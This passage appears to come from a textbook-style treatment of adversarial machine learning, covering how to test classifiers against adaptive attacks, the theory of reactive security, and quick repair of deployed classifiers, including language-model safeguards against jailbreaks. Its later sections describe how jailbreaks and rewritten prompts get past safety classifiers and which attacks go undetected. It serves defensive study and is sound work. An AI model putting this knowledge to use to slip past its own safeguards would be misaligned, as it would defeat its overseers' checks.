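Designers who do adapt their attacks can still miss a weakness. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) re-examined a defence against model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data, such as a person's face, from a trained model. The defence's designers had tried several changes to the attack, including a faster search and a different objective for the search. They had tried these two changes separately but never together, and the combination exposed a weakness. Testing every combination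 soon takes many runs. With ten optional changes, a tester needs ten runs to try each one alone, but 1,023 to try every combination.

### What no successes in 1,000 attempts means

Suppose a tester makes 1,000 independent attempts to get spam past a filter, and all of them fail. If each attempt has a probability p of succeeding, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

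If a tester makes 1,000 attempts and none succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 0.3%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no successes would be less than 5%. For n attempts without a success, the bound is roughly 3/n, so a designer who wants to show with the same confidence that fewer than one attempt in 100,000 succeeds needs about 300,000 attempts without a success.

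A rate of 0.3% may still be too high. A spammer who sends a million emails would get about 3,000 through. An attacker who needs only one success has a 95% chance of getting it in 1,000 attempts, the same number the tester made.

The calculation also assumes the attempts are independent. If the tester makes 20 versions of each of 50 emails, and all versions of an email tend to pass or fail together, the 1,000 attempts may provide little more information than 50 independent ones. The upper bound is then about 6%. When each attempt in a search builds on the one before, the tester should count complete searches rather than single queries.

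The bound applies only to the method that generated the attempts, used on similar emails against the same version of the filter. The test doesn't measure how often another method would succeed. In the PDF experiment, the detector missed two of the 4,972 samples it had previously caught, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.13% for the copying attack. Testing a million samples would have made that estimate more precise, but it wouldn't have revealed that the search by Xu and colleagues could succeed every time. All 5,000 attempts also copied the same harmless file, so the experiment tested only one disguise across many malicious files.

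A test that finds no weaknesses is more useful if real attackers use the same method as the tester. For example, if many spammers buy the same software for disguising emails, a designer can run that software and estimate how much of their spam will get through. The estimate stops being valid when the spammers switch to something else.

### Testing and verification

A test can reveal a weakness but can't show that there are none, because it gives only a lower bound on the damage an attacker can do. Verification is an attempt to prove that no input within a stated set can make the classifier fail.

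For a linear filter, simulating the best attack on a message can prove that no other attack of the same size would work. If the filter still blocks the message after the 20 word changes that lower the message's score most, no other 20 changes can get it through. Testing every combination would be infeasible, because there are more than 10⁶⁷ ways to choose 20 words from a vocabulary of 20,000.

Verifying a neural network is much harder, because the effect of changing one feature depends on the others. One approach that works for larger networks is randomised smoothing, which *Auto-ART* (2026) credits to Cohen and colleagues. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy, and gives the input the most common label. For two classes, if the network gives that label to a share p of the noisy copies, no change to the input smaller than

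R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and R is a Euclidean length. If σ is 0.5 and 90% of the copies get the same label, R is about 0.64. More noise can increase R, but it also makes the input harder to classify. In practice, the designer estimates p from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. Classifying so many copies also makes the method slow.

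Such guarantees are still narrow. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, published in May 2026, reports that they typically cover only changes even smaller than the ones that people fail to notice, and that they require a lot of computation. It concludes that no current defence combines provable guarantees with practical protection against the attacks that matter for deployed systems processing both images and text. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) mentions certified defences against poisoning that limit the damage an attacker can do with a fixed amount of corrupted training data.

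Like a worst-case test, a proof covers only the changes in the stated set. For malware, even defining that set is difficult, because it should include every altered file that still does what the attacker wants, and this requirement is hard to express as a distance between two files. A proof that the label can't change also doesn't show that the label was right.

### The designer as tester

Designers testing their own classifiers can inspect the weights and training data and make millions of queries without being blocked. They also know which parts of the design they trust least. Their tests can find serious weaknesses. *TriShieldRAG*, which describes a layered defence for language models that look up documents before answering, reports that an attacker can defeat the defence's first layer just by reading the published specification.

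But Šrndić and Laskov had complete access too, and still missed what Xu and colleagues found using scores alone. One reason was their assumption that attackers could only add content. They admitted they couldn't verify this, but thought adding content was much easier than changing a file's structure without breaking it. They also expected their detector to resist evasion partly because they thought suspicious features would be difficult to remove. If a designer relies on the same assumption when building and testing a classifier, the test can't reveal that the assumption is wrong. The assumption wasn't the only problem, though, since the gradient attack of Biggio and colleagues only added content and still evaded nonlinear classifiers, although those classifiers used different features.

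Designers also have a conflict of interest. Someone who wants to sell or publish a classifier benefits when a test finds no weaknesses, and has less reason to keep searching after an attack fails than after one succeeds. This can distort a test even if the designer is honest. Šrndić and Laskov described their experiment clearly enough for others to criticise it, and then helped to develop the attack that undermined their conclusion. Outside researchers have the opposite incentive, because a successful attack makes a better paper. They may give the attacker unrealistic access or count an attack as successful when the altered file no longer works.

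An owner can reduce both problems by giving independent testers the same access as the designer and agreeing with them on the threat model before they start. The testers don't have to defend the design, and the agreed threat model keeps them from claiming success under assumptions the owner considers irrelevant.

### Reducing false assurance

Testers should start with the strongest attacks already known. For image classifiers, a common choice is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. According to *Auto-ART*, AutoAttack's creators, Croce and Hein, re-tested more than 50 defended models and often found that the original estimates of robustness were more than ten percentage points too high. A standard set like this is only a minimum, because nobody has adapted it to the defence under test.

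The attacks used in a designer's test also have to be up to date. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (2025) reviewed tests of defences against backdoors, a form of poisoning that makes a classifier fail when an input contains a particular trigger. The five attacks that researchers used most often all dated from 2021 or earlier. The review recommends including different kinds of attack, both established and recent, rather than just increasing the number.

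The tester then has to check that the attack itself works. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) lists common configuration errors, such as stopping the search too early, choosing an unsuitable step size, or minimising the wrong quantity. Some checks can expose these errors:

- If the simulated attacker may change an input without limit, the attack should always succeed, because the attacker could replace the input with a legitimate one.
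- Searching for longer and keeping the best result should never reduce the success rate.
- If a search that ignores the gradient does better than one that uses it, the gradient is probably misleading the attack.

Trying the attack on an undefended classifier is also useful, but not enough. The copying attack of Šrndić and Laskov halved the detection rate of the linear SVM, so it would have passed this check. The first check might have helped more, because a simulated attacker who was free to remove suspicious paths could have made a malicious sample's features match those of the harmless file, and the detector would have classified it as harmless. The researchers would then have seen that their result depended on whether real attackers can remove those paths.

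Testers also need to confirm that apparently successful attacks really work. Xu and colleagues used a program to check that each altered PDF file was still malicious, and Nasr and colleagues manually checked that their attacks weren't just exploiting flaws in the scoring.

Publishing the code and the trained model lets other people repeat the test and try attacks that the designer didn't think of. Xu and colleagues chose Hidost and PDFrate partly because open-source implementations were available. But publication also lets attackers practise in private, so the owner of a commercial detector may prefer to share the code with selected testers under a confidentiality agreement. Either way, a claim such as "robust to evasion" is too vague for another tester to challenge. The test report should state which attack failed, what it was allowed to change, and how many independent attempts the testers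 made, as in "no successes in 1,000 independent attempts by an attack that could add up to 20 words".

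## When learning from past attacks is enough

Testing a classifier in advance takes effort whether or not real attackers ever use the weaknesses the tests find, and the tests may miss the attack that works, as happened with the PDF detector. A reactive designer works only on stopping attacks that have already occurred. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) proved mathematically that, under certain conditions, a defender who learns from all past attacks does almost as well as one using the best fixed defence that anyone with complete knowledge of the system could have chosen. This result challenges security specialists, who often dismiss reactive defence as chasing the latest bug.

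The result is about a company's computer network, not a classifier. The defender in the model is the company's head of security, whose budget is too small to cover every weakness.

### Return on attack

The model represents the network as a directed graph, a set of points (vertices) joined by arrows (edges). Each vertex is a state of the system, such as "the attacker controls the web server", and each edge is a step that takes the attacker from one state to another. An attack is a path through the graph from a fixed starting vertex. Each vertex has a reward, and the attacker's payoff is the sum of the rewards along the path.

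The defender divides a budget B among the edges. Money spent on an edge makes it more expensive for the attacker to use:

cost(a, d) = Σ d(e)/w(e), summed over the edges e in attack a

Here d(e) is the money on edge e, and w(e) is the edge's attack surface, which measures how hard it is to defend. Barth and colleagues compare this to bricking up a hallway, where a wider hallway needs more bricks for a wall of the same height. The return on attack is then

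ROA(a, d) = payoff(a)/cost(a, d)

If the return is low enough, they expect attackers to turn to another company or to honest work. The measure leaves out the company's losses, which can be much larger than the attacker's earnings.

In their data-centre example, an attacker on the internet can break into a web server, which has a reward of 1, and go on from there to a database with a reward of 9. The edge to the web server has an attack surface of 1. The edge to the database has a surface of only 1/9, because a database accepts a much narrower range of inputs. Barth and colleagues don't state the budget, but a budget of 2 reproduces their results:

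| Allocation | Return from stopping at the web server | Return from going on to the database |
|---|---|---|
| 1 on each edge | 1/1 = 1 | 10/(1 + 9) = 1 |
| 2 on the database edge | 1/0, unbounded | 10/18 ≈ 0.56 |
| 2 on the web-server edge | 1/2 = 0.5 | 10/2 = 5 |

The even split is the best fixed defence, because any other division raises one of the two returns above 1. Security specialists call this defence in depth. In a network where only one state has a reward, the best defence in the model is a perimeter. The defender finds the group of edges with the smallest total attack surface that cuts that state off from the starting state, and spends the whole budget on those edges.

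### The repeated game

The attacker and defender play many rounds. In each one:

1. The defender chooses how to divide the budget.
2. The attacker, who can see the division, chooses a path.
3. The defender learns which edges the attacker used and their attack surfaces.
4. The attacker pays the cost and collects the payoff.

Barth and colleagues compare two defenders. The proactive defender knows the whole graph and every reward from the start, but must commit to one allocation for the whole game. The reactive defender starts with no information, discovers an edge only when an attack uses it, and never learns the rewards. It spends nothing on an edge until someone attacks that edge.

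The reactive defender follows a method called multiplicative update. Each known edge gets a weight

weight(e) = β^(−n(e)/w(e))

where n(e) is the number of past attacks that used the edge and β is a number between 0 and 1. The edge's share of the budget is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Suppose that there are two edges with attack surfaces of 1, that β is fixed at 0.5, and that attackers have used one edge three times and the other once. The weights are 2³ = 8 and 2¹ = 2, so the edges get 80% and 20% of the budget.

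A smaller β makes the defender react more strongly. With β = 0.1, the same four attacks would move 99% of the budget to the first edge, and with β = 0.9 only 55%. Strong reactions are risky. If the defender always moved the whole budget to the edge attacked last, an attacker could alternate between the two edges and never pay anything. The actual algorithm therefore raises β towards 1 as the game goes on:

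β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln m/(t + 1)))

after t attacks on m known edges. In the two-edge example, this gives β ≈ 0.65 after four attacks and a split of about 70% to 30%. The algorithm counts old and recent attacks equally. The paper's closing advice to security managers differs on this point, because it tells them to discount past attacks exponentially.

### The guarantee and its proof

Barth and colleagues prove one theorem about the attacker's profit, which is payoff minus cost, and another about the return on attack. After T rounds, the attacker's average profit against the reactive defender exceeds the average profit against any fixed allocation by at most

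B√(ln|E|/(2T)) + B(ln|E| + r)/T

where |E| is the number of edges and r is the average of 1/w(e) over all of them. With two edges of surface 1 and a budget of 1, the excess is at most about 0.076 per round after 100 rounds and 0.006 after 10,000.

For the return on attack, the theorem states that for any ε > 0

ROA(reactive)/ROA(best fixed) ≤ 1 + ε

once the game has lasted long enough. The paper's introduction gives the necessary number of rounds as of order 1/ε, but the exact condition in the theorem makes it of order 1/ε²:

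T ≥ [(13/√2)(1 + 1/ε)W]² ln|E|

where W is the total attack surface of the edges that leave the starting point.

The proof starts from the fact that both defenders face the same attacks, so the attacker's payoff is the same and only the costs differ. Since cost is a weighted sum of the allocation, an existing theorem about multiplicative updates limits how far the reactive defender's total can fall behind. Not knowing the edges in advance adds only a fixed amount to this gap, because each edge can be new to the defender only once. The ratio of the two totals approaches 1 because the total cost to the attacker grows with the number of rounds, while the gap grows only with the square root of that number.

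No reactive method could need fewer rounds, apart from a constant factor. Barth and colleagues show this with an attacker who tosses a coin each round to choose between two identical edges. Past attacks then don't help predict the next one, so every reactive defender with a budget of 1 imposes an average cost of 1/2 per round on the attacker. But in 100 tosses, the more frequent side comes up about 54 times on average, so a fixed defence that had put its whole budget on that edge would have cost the attacker 54 instead of 50. In 10,000 tosses, the figures are about 5,040 and 5,000. Making the relative gap ten times smaller therefore takes a hundred times as many rounds.

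The constant in the theorem is very conservative. For two edges, it requires about 28,000 rounds to guarantee a ratio of at most 1.1, while the profit bound guarantees this after 240. By then, the best fixed defence has cost the attacker at least 120, and the reactive defence at most about 11 less, so the ratio is below 1.1. The number of edges leading from the start matters more. With 20 equal edges instead of two, the profit bound requires about 74,000 rounds.

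The proof also assumes that every attack surface is at least 1, but the database edge has a smaller one. Multiplying the surfaces and the budget by nine satisfies the assumption without changing the cost of any attack.

### Where reacting does better

The theorem compares the reactive defender with a proactive defender who knows everything. A real proactive defender has to guess what attackers want, and Barth and colleagues give examples in which a wrong guess leads to large losses.

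In one example, eight edges lead from the start to eight different states, only one of which has a reward, worth 8. A proactive defender who doesn't know which state has the reward has little choice but to divide the budget equally. With a budget of 8, the attacker then pays 1 for a payoff of 8. The reactive defender loses the first round completely, but then puts the whole budget on the edge that the attacker used. If the attacker keeps going after the same reward, the attacker's cumulative return after ten attacks is 80/72, or about 1.1.

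The defender may also be wrong about what the attacker maximises. Suppose a satellite office has a reward of 1, headquarters has a reward of 10, both edges have a surface of 1, and the budget is 9. To minimise the attacker's profit, the defender should put all 9 on headquarters, which leaves a profit of 1 from either target. But attacking the satellite office then costs nothing, so its return on attack is unbounded. A defender who minimised the return would put about 0.8 on the satellite office and the rest on headquarters, which holds the return to about 1.2 on both. The reactive algorithm doesn't depend on whether the attacker maximises profit or return, since both theorems hold for the same updates.

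Real attackers also overlook opportunities. If a software company finds five equally serious flaws in its product but attackers know of only one, repairing all five at the same pace puts most of the effort into preventing attacks that nobody makes. A reactive defender would concentrate on the flaw in use, which saves effort only as long as attackers don't discover the other four.

### Attackers who respond to the defence

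Both theorems score the fixed defence on the attacks that the reactive defender provoked, though the fixed defence might have provoked different ones. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, criticised this kind of comparison, which was standard in the theory of learning from repeated decisions. They proposed policy regret, which compares the learner's losses with those a fixed choice would have suffered if the opponent had responded to it.

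Arora and colleagues prove that no learning method can keep policy regret small against every opponent with unlimited memory. Their proof uses an opponent who punishes the learner's first move for ever. For example, a criminal gang might probe a company once, leave for good if the attempt costs it anything, and otherwise come back every month. A reactive defender begins with no defence, so the gang keeps coming back. A company that had defended the entrance from the start would have seen only one attempt. The usual comparison finds little difference between the two defences because it assumes the fixed one would have faced the whole series of attacks.

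But the guarantee of Barth and colleagues still has value against such a gang. In the data-centre example, the even split holds the return to 1 on every possible attack, and therefore on any series of attacks that the reactive defender might provoke. The guarantee then means that the reactive defender also holds the return to little more than 1 in the long run, however the attacker adapts. The comparison leaves out deterrence, the attacks that never happen because a defence is already in place. This omission is odd, because discouraging attackers is the reason the model uses return on attack.

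Arora and colleagues show how to learn against an opponent that remembers only the last few rounds. The learner keeps each choice for a block of rounds longer than the opponent's memory and updates only at the end of the block, so most of the block shows how the opponent responds to a settled defence. Learning is slower, with regret over T rounds growing as T^(2/3) instead of the √T of a standard problem. Ignoring constants, regret over a million rounds is 10,000 instead of 1,000. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) also assumes an opponent with limited memory and calls policy regret the natural benchmark for strategic opponents.

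An attacker can also mislead a defender who tries to learn what the attacker wants. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one guard and two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either target succeeds. The attacker gains 3 from A and 1 from B. If the defender knows these values, it guards A three-quarters of the time, which makes the two targets equally attractive to the attacker and limits the defender's expected loss to 1/4. If the attacker behaves as though A were worth only 1, the defender learns to guard each target half the time. The attacker keeps attacking A, and its expected gain doubles from 3/4 to 3/2, while the defender's expected loss doubles to 1/2.

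Gan and colleagues prove that in such games the attacker can always do best by leading the defender to the strategy that is safest against an unknown attacker, which the defender could have computed without observing anything. They propose that the defender announce a rule that departs slightly from what it has learned. If the defender guards B 49% of the time instead of 50%, an attacker who claims to value the targets equally has to attack B to keep up the pretence, and gains less than it would by being honest.

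The multiplicative-update defender is harder to fool in this way because it keeps moving the budget towards A for as long as the attacks on A continue, whereas the defender in the guard example infers the attacker's values and then stops learning.

A more general weakness appears when the defender's losses don't mirror the attacker's gains. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies a player who knows that the opponent is learning. Many learning methods, including the multiplicative update, favour whatever has worked best on average so far. In some games where such a learner has more than two options, the other player can earn more than by announcing a plan and letting the learner respond as well as possible. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) reports that this advantage can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.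 Learners can prevent it by meeting a stricter standard called no swap regret, which also checks their past choices against rules such as "each time I guarded A, I should have guarded B".

This can't happen in the model of Barth and colleagues, where the defender tries only to maximise the attacker's cost. But real companies care about their own losses, and a customer database that earns a thief little may be very expensive to lose. *Omniscient Attacker in Stochastic Security Games with Interdependent Nodes* (2025) simulated an attacker who knows how the defender learns and exploits it, and this attacker consistently earned more than the defender did. That result alone doesn't show a fixed defence would have done better.

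### How much to spend before the first attack

Barth and colleagues' reactive defender starts with no defences. In *The Iterated Weakest Link*, Böhme and Moore (2010) let the defender choose how many to buy in advance. Their defender protects an asset worth $1 million against 25 threats. It knows the price of each defence but can only estimate what each attack would cost the attacker. The attacker knows the true costs and uses the cheapest attack still open, provided it is profitable. One version of the defender can invest only once, and another can add defences after each attack.

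| | No uncertainty | Level 1 | Level 4 | Level 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single chance: defences bought | 11 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Single chance: rounds with an attack | 0% | 2.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Single chance: return on security spending | 51.5% | 31.2% | none | none |
| Later additions allowed: defences bought in advance | 11 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Later additions allowed: rounds with an attack | 0% | 6.1% | 15.7% | 32.7% |
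| Later additions allowed: return on security spending | 51.5% | 52.8% | 35.2% | 18.9% |

If the defender knows every cost, waiting brings no benefit. At uncertainty level 1, a defender who can add defences later buys fewer at first and suffers more attacks, but gets a better return because the attacks show where to spend. At levels 4 and 8, a defender with only one chance to buy defences buys none, while one who can add them later still buys some in advance. The best plan therefore combines advance and later spending, even when uncertainty is high.

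Böhme and Moore also find that buying more defence in advance is worthwhile when uncertainty is moderate and the defender faces large costs it can't recover. This fits Barth and colleagues' condition that the defender must be able to move the budget freely. Böhme and Moore's model counts only the defender's own costs, so it may understate the cost of a breach that mainly harms customers or strangers.

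A real example comes from British banks. When the banks introduced PINs for card payments, fraud in shops fell, but thieves moved to cash machines abroad and to purchases made without the card. The banks had expected some of this, but not how quickly it would happen. Many then began giving customers devices that check the PIN for online payments.

### From a network to a classifier

Parts of the network model carry over to a spam filter. The edges could be ways of disguising a message, such as misspelling words or putting the text in a picture or PDF attachment. The budget could be the engineers' time, and the attacker's cost could be the extra work or bandwidth a disguise requires. The condition that no single attack is catastrophic also holds, since one more advertisement in an inbox does little harm. That condition may fail for the biometric lock on a vault because, as Barth and colleagues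 concede, the defender has no next round in which to use what it learned from a catastrophic attack.

The assumption that the defender sees every attack is much less realistic. A company may find traces of a break-in in its logs, but a spam filter has no record that a message it let through was spam unless a user reports it. Suppose that spammers use two disguises ten times each, and the designer notices every use of the first but only one use of the second. With β fixed at 0.5, the weights are 1,024 and 2, so 99.8% of the effort goes to the disguise that the designer already notices every time. The theorem's guarantee does not cover this case, because the algorithm uses the wrong counts.

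The budget is also harder to move, because defending against some attacks, such as image spam, requires new software and not just retraining. Barth and colleagues assume that an attacker's costs rise smoothly with the defender's spending. They acknowledge that this doesn't describe a single repair, which has no effect until it is finished, but they think it suits an executive who oversees many repairs.

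The model has no legitimate users, so spending more on an edge hurts only the attacker, whereas a stricter spam rule also blocks ordinary mail. Edges are also independent, so strengthening one doesn't change the others. In a linear filter, by contrast, changing the weight of one word changes the score of every message that contains it.

Attackers can also corrupt what a defender learns from past attacks. In the network model, a misleading attack still costs the attacker as much as any other and still reveals a real path. Poisoning a classifier, by contrast, can teach it a false rule. *Secure Learning and Learning for Security*, the doctoral thesis of Rubinstein, one of the paper's co-authors, treats learning as both a means of defence and a target for attack.

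Barth and colleagues show that many uncoordinated attackers are equivalent to one attacker who chooses at random, so a day's spam counts as a single round if the designer updates the filter once a day. At that pace, the 240 rounds of the two-edge example take eight months, and the 74,000 rounds for 20 ways in take two centuries. A large volume of spam therefore doesn't by itself make the theorem apply soon, although these figures are guarantees against the worst possible attacker and a filter would usually learn faster.

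### What the comparison means for testing

Unlike the proactive defender in the theorem, a designer who runs penetration tests doesn't know the whole graph, because no test reveals all of it, but can test again before each new version and change the defence every time. Barth and colleagues say that their results stay much the same if the proactive defender may revise the allocation a fixed number of times, though they omit the details. They don't cover a defender who revises it indefinitely.

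Testing and reacting can also support each other. A reactive defender leaves every edge undefended until someone attacks it, and a tester can find some of those edges first. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends Böhme and Moore's model to include security work before release, which reduces the defender's uncertainty and raises the attacker's costs. A designer could treat the tester's successful attacks as the first observations, then revise the priorities in response to real attacks. If a test had shown in 2004 that text in pictures got past the filter, the designer could have started work on the missing software and judged its urgency from the share of image spam in the mail.

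Designers can use observed attacks to decide which countermeasures to remove as well as which to add. Katz and Livshits (2016), in *Toward an Evidence-based Design for Reactive Security Policies and Mechanisms*, point out that attackers often abandon old methods but defenders rarely retire old countermeasures, because they can seldom prove that these are no longer useful. The computing load and false positives from each countermeasure therefore add up. Katz and Livshits want defenders to adjust their mechanisms to evidence of current attacks. However, a method may have disappeared only because the countermeasure works, and may return once the countermeasure is removed, as the spammers' old words did in the simulated game of Dalvi and colleagues.

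## Detecting attacks and updating a deployed classifier

The theorem on reactive defence assumes that the defender sees each attack as it happens and can adjust before the next one. A designer who repairs a deployed classifier has more to do, and attackers keep getting through until the last step is finished. For a spam filter, the steps are:

1. Monitor the filter's inputs and scores, and collect users' reports of spam that it missed.
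2. Recognise an attack, for instance by noticing that many of the reported emails carry their text in a PDF attachment.
3. Label examples, separating the PDF spam from ordinary invoices.
4. Retrain the filter on the labelled emails, or add a rule that catches them.
5. Check the changed filter for new errors, both on ordinary mail and on older kinds of spam.
6. Redeploy it and go back to monitoring.

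### The cost of delay

A designer can estimate how many attacks will succeed in the meantime:

successes = attempts per day × success rate × (days to detect + days to repair)

If an attacker makes 1,000 attempts a day and 60% succeed, a defender who takes five days to detect the attack and two more to repair the filter lets 4,200 attempts through. Halving the detection time reduces that to 2,700, while halving the repair time instead reduces it to 3,600.

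Detection can take longer than repair because evidence builds up slowly. If 600 spam messages get past the classifier each day and users report only 1% of them, the designer receives six reports a day. A designer who wants 30 examples before acting therefore has to wait five days. Acting on 15 examples would halve the wait but cause more false alarms.

Letting through 2,700 advertisements may be tolerable, but one successful attack may be too many if the classifier is there to stop a language model from helping someone build a weapon. Even a designer who detected and repaired the failure within an hour would allow 25. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rapid Response* for repairing language-model safeguards quickly, but they accept that this may not be enough when a single output can cause substantial harm. They expect quick repair to work better when misuse takes many exchanges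 with the model, or when attackers try a new method on minor requests first, because the designer then has time to notice.

### Classifiers that are easier to repair

Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, use two quantities to describe the contest between attacker and designer. The first, δ_P, is the time and effort an attacker needs to degrade the classifier, and the second, δ_R, is the time the designer needs to detect the damage and repair it. Proactive defence is meant to increase δ_P, and reactive defence is meant to reduce δ_R.

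Suppose attackers need 21 days to find a way past a classifier, and the designer needs seven days to detect and repair the failure. The classifier then works for 21 days out of every 28, or 75% of the time. Either doubling the attackers' time or halving the designer's would raise this to about 86%. But if the change that doubles the attackers' time also makes detection and repair take 30 days, the classifier works only about 58% of the time.

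Sethi and colleagues argue that some popular defences make a classifier harder to evade but make successful attacks harder to detect, without their designers noticing. For example, a classifier might have ten yes-or-no features, with all ten present in every legitimate training input and none in any malicious one. A restrictive classifier accepts only inputs with all ten, so a random input has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing. But an attack that passes is identical to a legitimate input, and retraining on the same features cannot separate them. The designer has to invent new features and collect new data, as designers of spam filters did when spammers moved their text into images. A simple classifier that checks one feature accepts 512 possible inputs, only one of which matches the legitimate data. An attacker who gets past it will probably have left other features wrong, and the designer can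 use those to recognise the attack and retrain.

The researchers tested this on records of mouse movements, which a website can use to tell people from bots. A restrictive classifier, trained only on human movements, accepted 88% of the simulated attack samples, and an ordinary classifier, trained on both human and bot movements, accepted 99%. But 23% of the samples aimed at the restrictive classifier closely resembled the human data, compared with 1% for the ordinary one.

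The researchers themselves propose keeping some useful features out of the deployed classifier, so that an attacker who learns only by querying it can't discover that these features matter. On a collection of phishing and harmless web pages, leaving out a random half of the features lowered accuracy from 93.1% to 89.4%. The attack got past the deployed classifier 99% of the time whether it used all the features or only half. However, a second classifier trained on the reserved features missed only 47% of the attack samples, so the designer could still detect about half of them and use them for retraining.

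This reserve depends on secrecy. Sethi and colleagues say it respects Kerckhoffs's principle because the attacker can know that the features exist without knowing that they are important. But an attacker who learned about the reserve could imitate those features too, and once the designer uses the second classifier to block inputs, attackers can query it as well. The simulated attackers could also submit anything that passed, whereas a spammer has to deliver an advertisement.

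### Learning from a few examples

Safeguard classifiers check the inputs or outputs of a language model and block dangerous content. Peng and colleagues proposed that designers learn to block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples, instead of trying to make classifiers resist every jailbreak in advance. Their benchmark simulates this with six published jailbreak strategies and three language models, each guarded by the Llama Guard 2 classifier.

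The defender sees one or more successful examples of each attack strategy. A language model then writes up to 1,000 imitations per strategy, aimed at other harmful requests, and the defender retrains the classifier on the examples, the imitations and an equal number of harmless prompts. After one example of each strategy, the success rate fell by 99.6% for further attacks using the same strategies and by 93.6% for attacks using altered versions that the defender had not seen. The imitations were responsible for much of this drop, as the average success rate across both groups of attacks was about 12% without them and 1.3% with them.

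Peng and colleagues also tried adding rules instead of retraining. Text patterns written by a language model from one example of each attack reduced the success of the original attacks more than fifteenfold, but they did noticeably worse than retraining against altered versions of those attacks. A rule may therefore be a good first repair while the designer prepares a better one.

The benchmark takes for granted that someone can recognise a successful jailbreak after the model has answered. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, tried to automate that step by looking for unfamiliar prompts. Their classifier, a small language model, represents each prompt x as a list of numbers f(x) and measures how far it lies from the training prompts:

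d(x) = min over c of √((f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c))

Here c is the class (safe or unsafe), μ_c is the average of the training prompts in that class, and Σ describes how much the training prompts vary. If d(x) is higher than it is for 99% of training prompts, the system treats the prompt as unfamiliar and updates the classifier on it.

Yang and colleagues made 1,050 test prompts by applying ten published jailbreak methods to unsafe requests, and the system flagged about 95% of them. They then updated the classifier with flagged prompts, one at a time. The classifier reached its best detection rate within two updates for half of the methods, but needed 38 for the slowest one.

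*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) stores attacks in a searchable collection instead of retraining. One program compares each incoming prompt with stored jailbreak prompts and with summaries of research papers on jailbreaks. If the prompt passes, another program checks the language model's answer. When the second check catches an attack that the first one missed, the system adds the prompt to its collection. When the collection started empty and grew only through this feedback, the first check's detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80% after about 90 attack prompts. With a full collection, the two checks together caught 93.9% of jailbreaks against one of the language models tested.

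| | Were the attacks new? | What happened to legitimate inputs? | Could the attacker respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Published strategies, plus altered versions that the researchers chose | Refusals rose slightly | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Ten published methods, after the detector had trained on 17,176 other jailbreak prompts | Not reported separately from unsafe prompts | No |
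| Chang and colleagues | The full collection already held papers or prompts for several of the methods tested | The system blocked 16 of 1,000, against one for Llama Guard 4 | In two limited tests |

None of the three experiments used an attack invented after the defence was finished. The system in Chang and colleagues' feedback test at least started without stored examples, and its results depended on how much the attacks varied. Detection approached 100% for methods that reuse a fixed template, but stayed much lower for two methods in which a language model keeps rewriting the prompt.

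The small rise in refusals that Peng and colleagues found is also a favourable estimate. They adjusted the threshold to keep refusals on the training data at their old level, and the harmless training prompts and the test prompts came from the same collection of user conversations. They note that this may have helped the classifier.

Peng and colleagues leave the study of attackers who know about the rapid-response method to future research. Chang and colleagues simulated an attacker who replaced words with synonyms until a prompt no longer resembled the stored ones. Of 1,440 rewritten prompts, 1.4% produced a jailbreak, compared with 4.9% of the originals. Rewriting therefore weakened the attack, and a real attacker would have kept the originals. The simulated attacker also stopped once a prompt evaded the comparison with stored prompts, and never tried to evade the comparison with research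 papers or the check on answers. In their other test, Chang and colleagues added text intended to confuse the first check, and its detection rate fell from 93.1% to 85.9% at worst.

### Attacks that nobody notices

A designer can't learn from an undetected attack. Chang and colleagues looked separately at prompts that made the language model give a harmful answer. The first check missed 13.7% of these, and the second check caught only 15.9% of those the first had missed. The system would therefore have learned nothing from about five in six of its failures. More traffic wouldn't help if the second check keeps missing the same kind of answer.

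The distance test of Yang and colleagues works best on prompts with an unusual form, such as encoded text. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* that a harmful request in ordinary language may never trigger it. Yang and colleagues also used only prompts that the detector had flagged, both to update the classifier and to test the updates, so the final detection rates leave out the attacks that the detector missed.

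Ming and colleagues describe a system that the security company Sangfor has used since April to repair its own safeguard classifier. It collects new jailbreak methods from customers, internal tests, research papers and security forums. To find new harmful subjects, it compares the meaning of each conversation with the training data and groups the unfamiliar ones. Staff review a group once it contains at least 30 conversations. Customers still find most of the missing subjects, for example when a bank notices that the classifier has let through requests for help with gambling.

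Once staff confirm a new threat, the system generates about 4,000 training examples, retrains the classifier and checks the result. Ming and colleagues report that this takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process it replaced. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without further help. These are the company's figures for its own product. The times appear to start when staff confirm the threat, so they would exclude any time the attack went unnoticed.

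### Wrong labels

Retraining on every unfamiliar input would be risky, because unfamiliar inputs are mostly harmless. In Yang and colleagues' test, the reported precision implies that the detector flagged about 33 of 954 harmless prompts, or 3.5%. Suppose it performs the same on a service that receives 100,000 prompts, 100 of them jailbreaks. It would flag about 95 jailbreaks and nearly 3,500 harmless prompts. If the system then labelled every flagged prompt as unsafe, over 97% of its new training examples would be mislabelled. The experiment avoided this problem by updating the classifier only on real jailbreaks.

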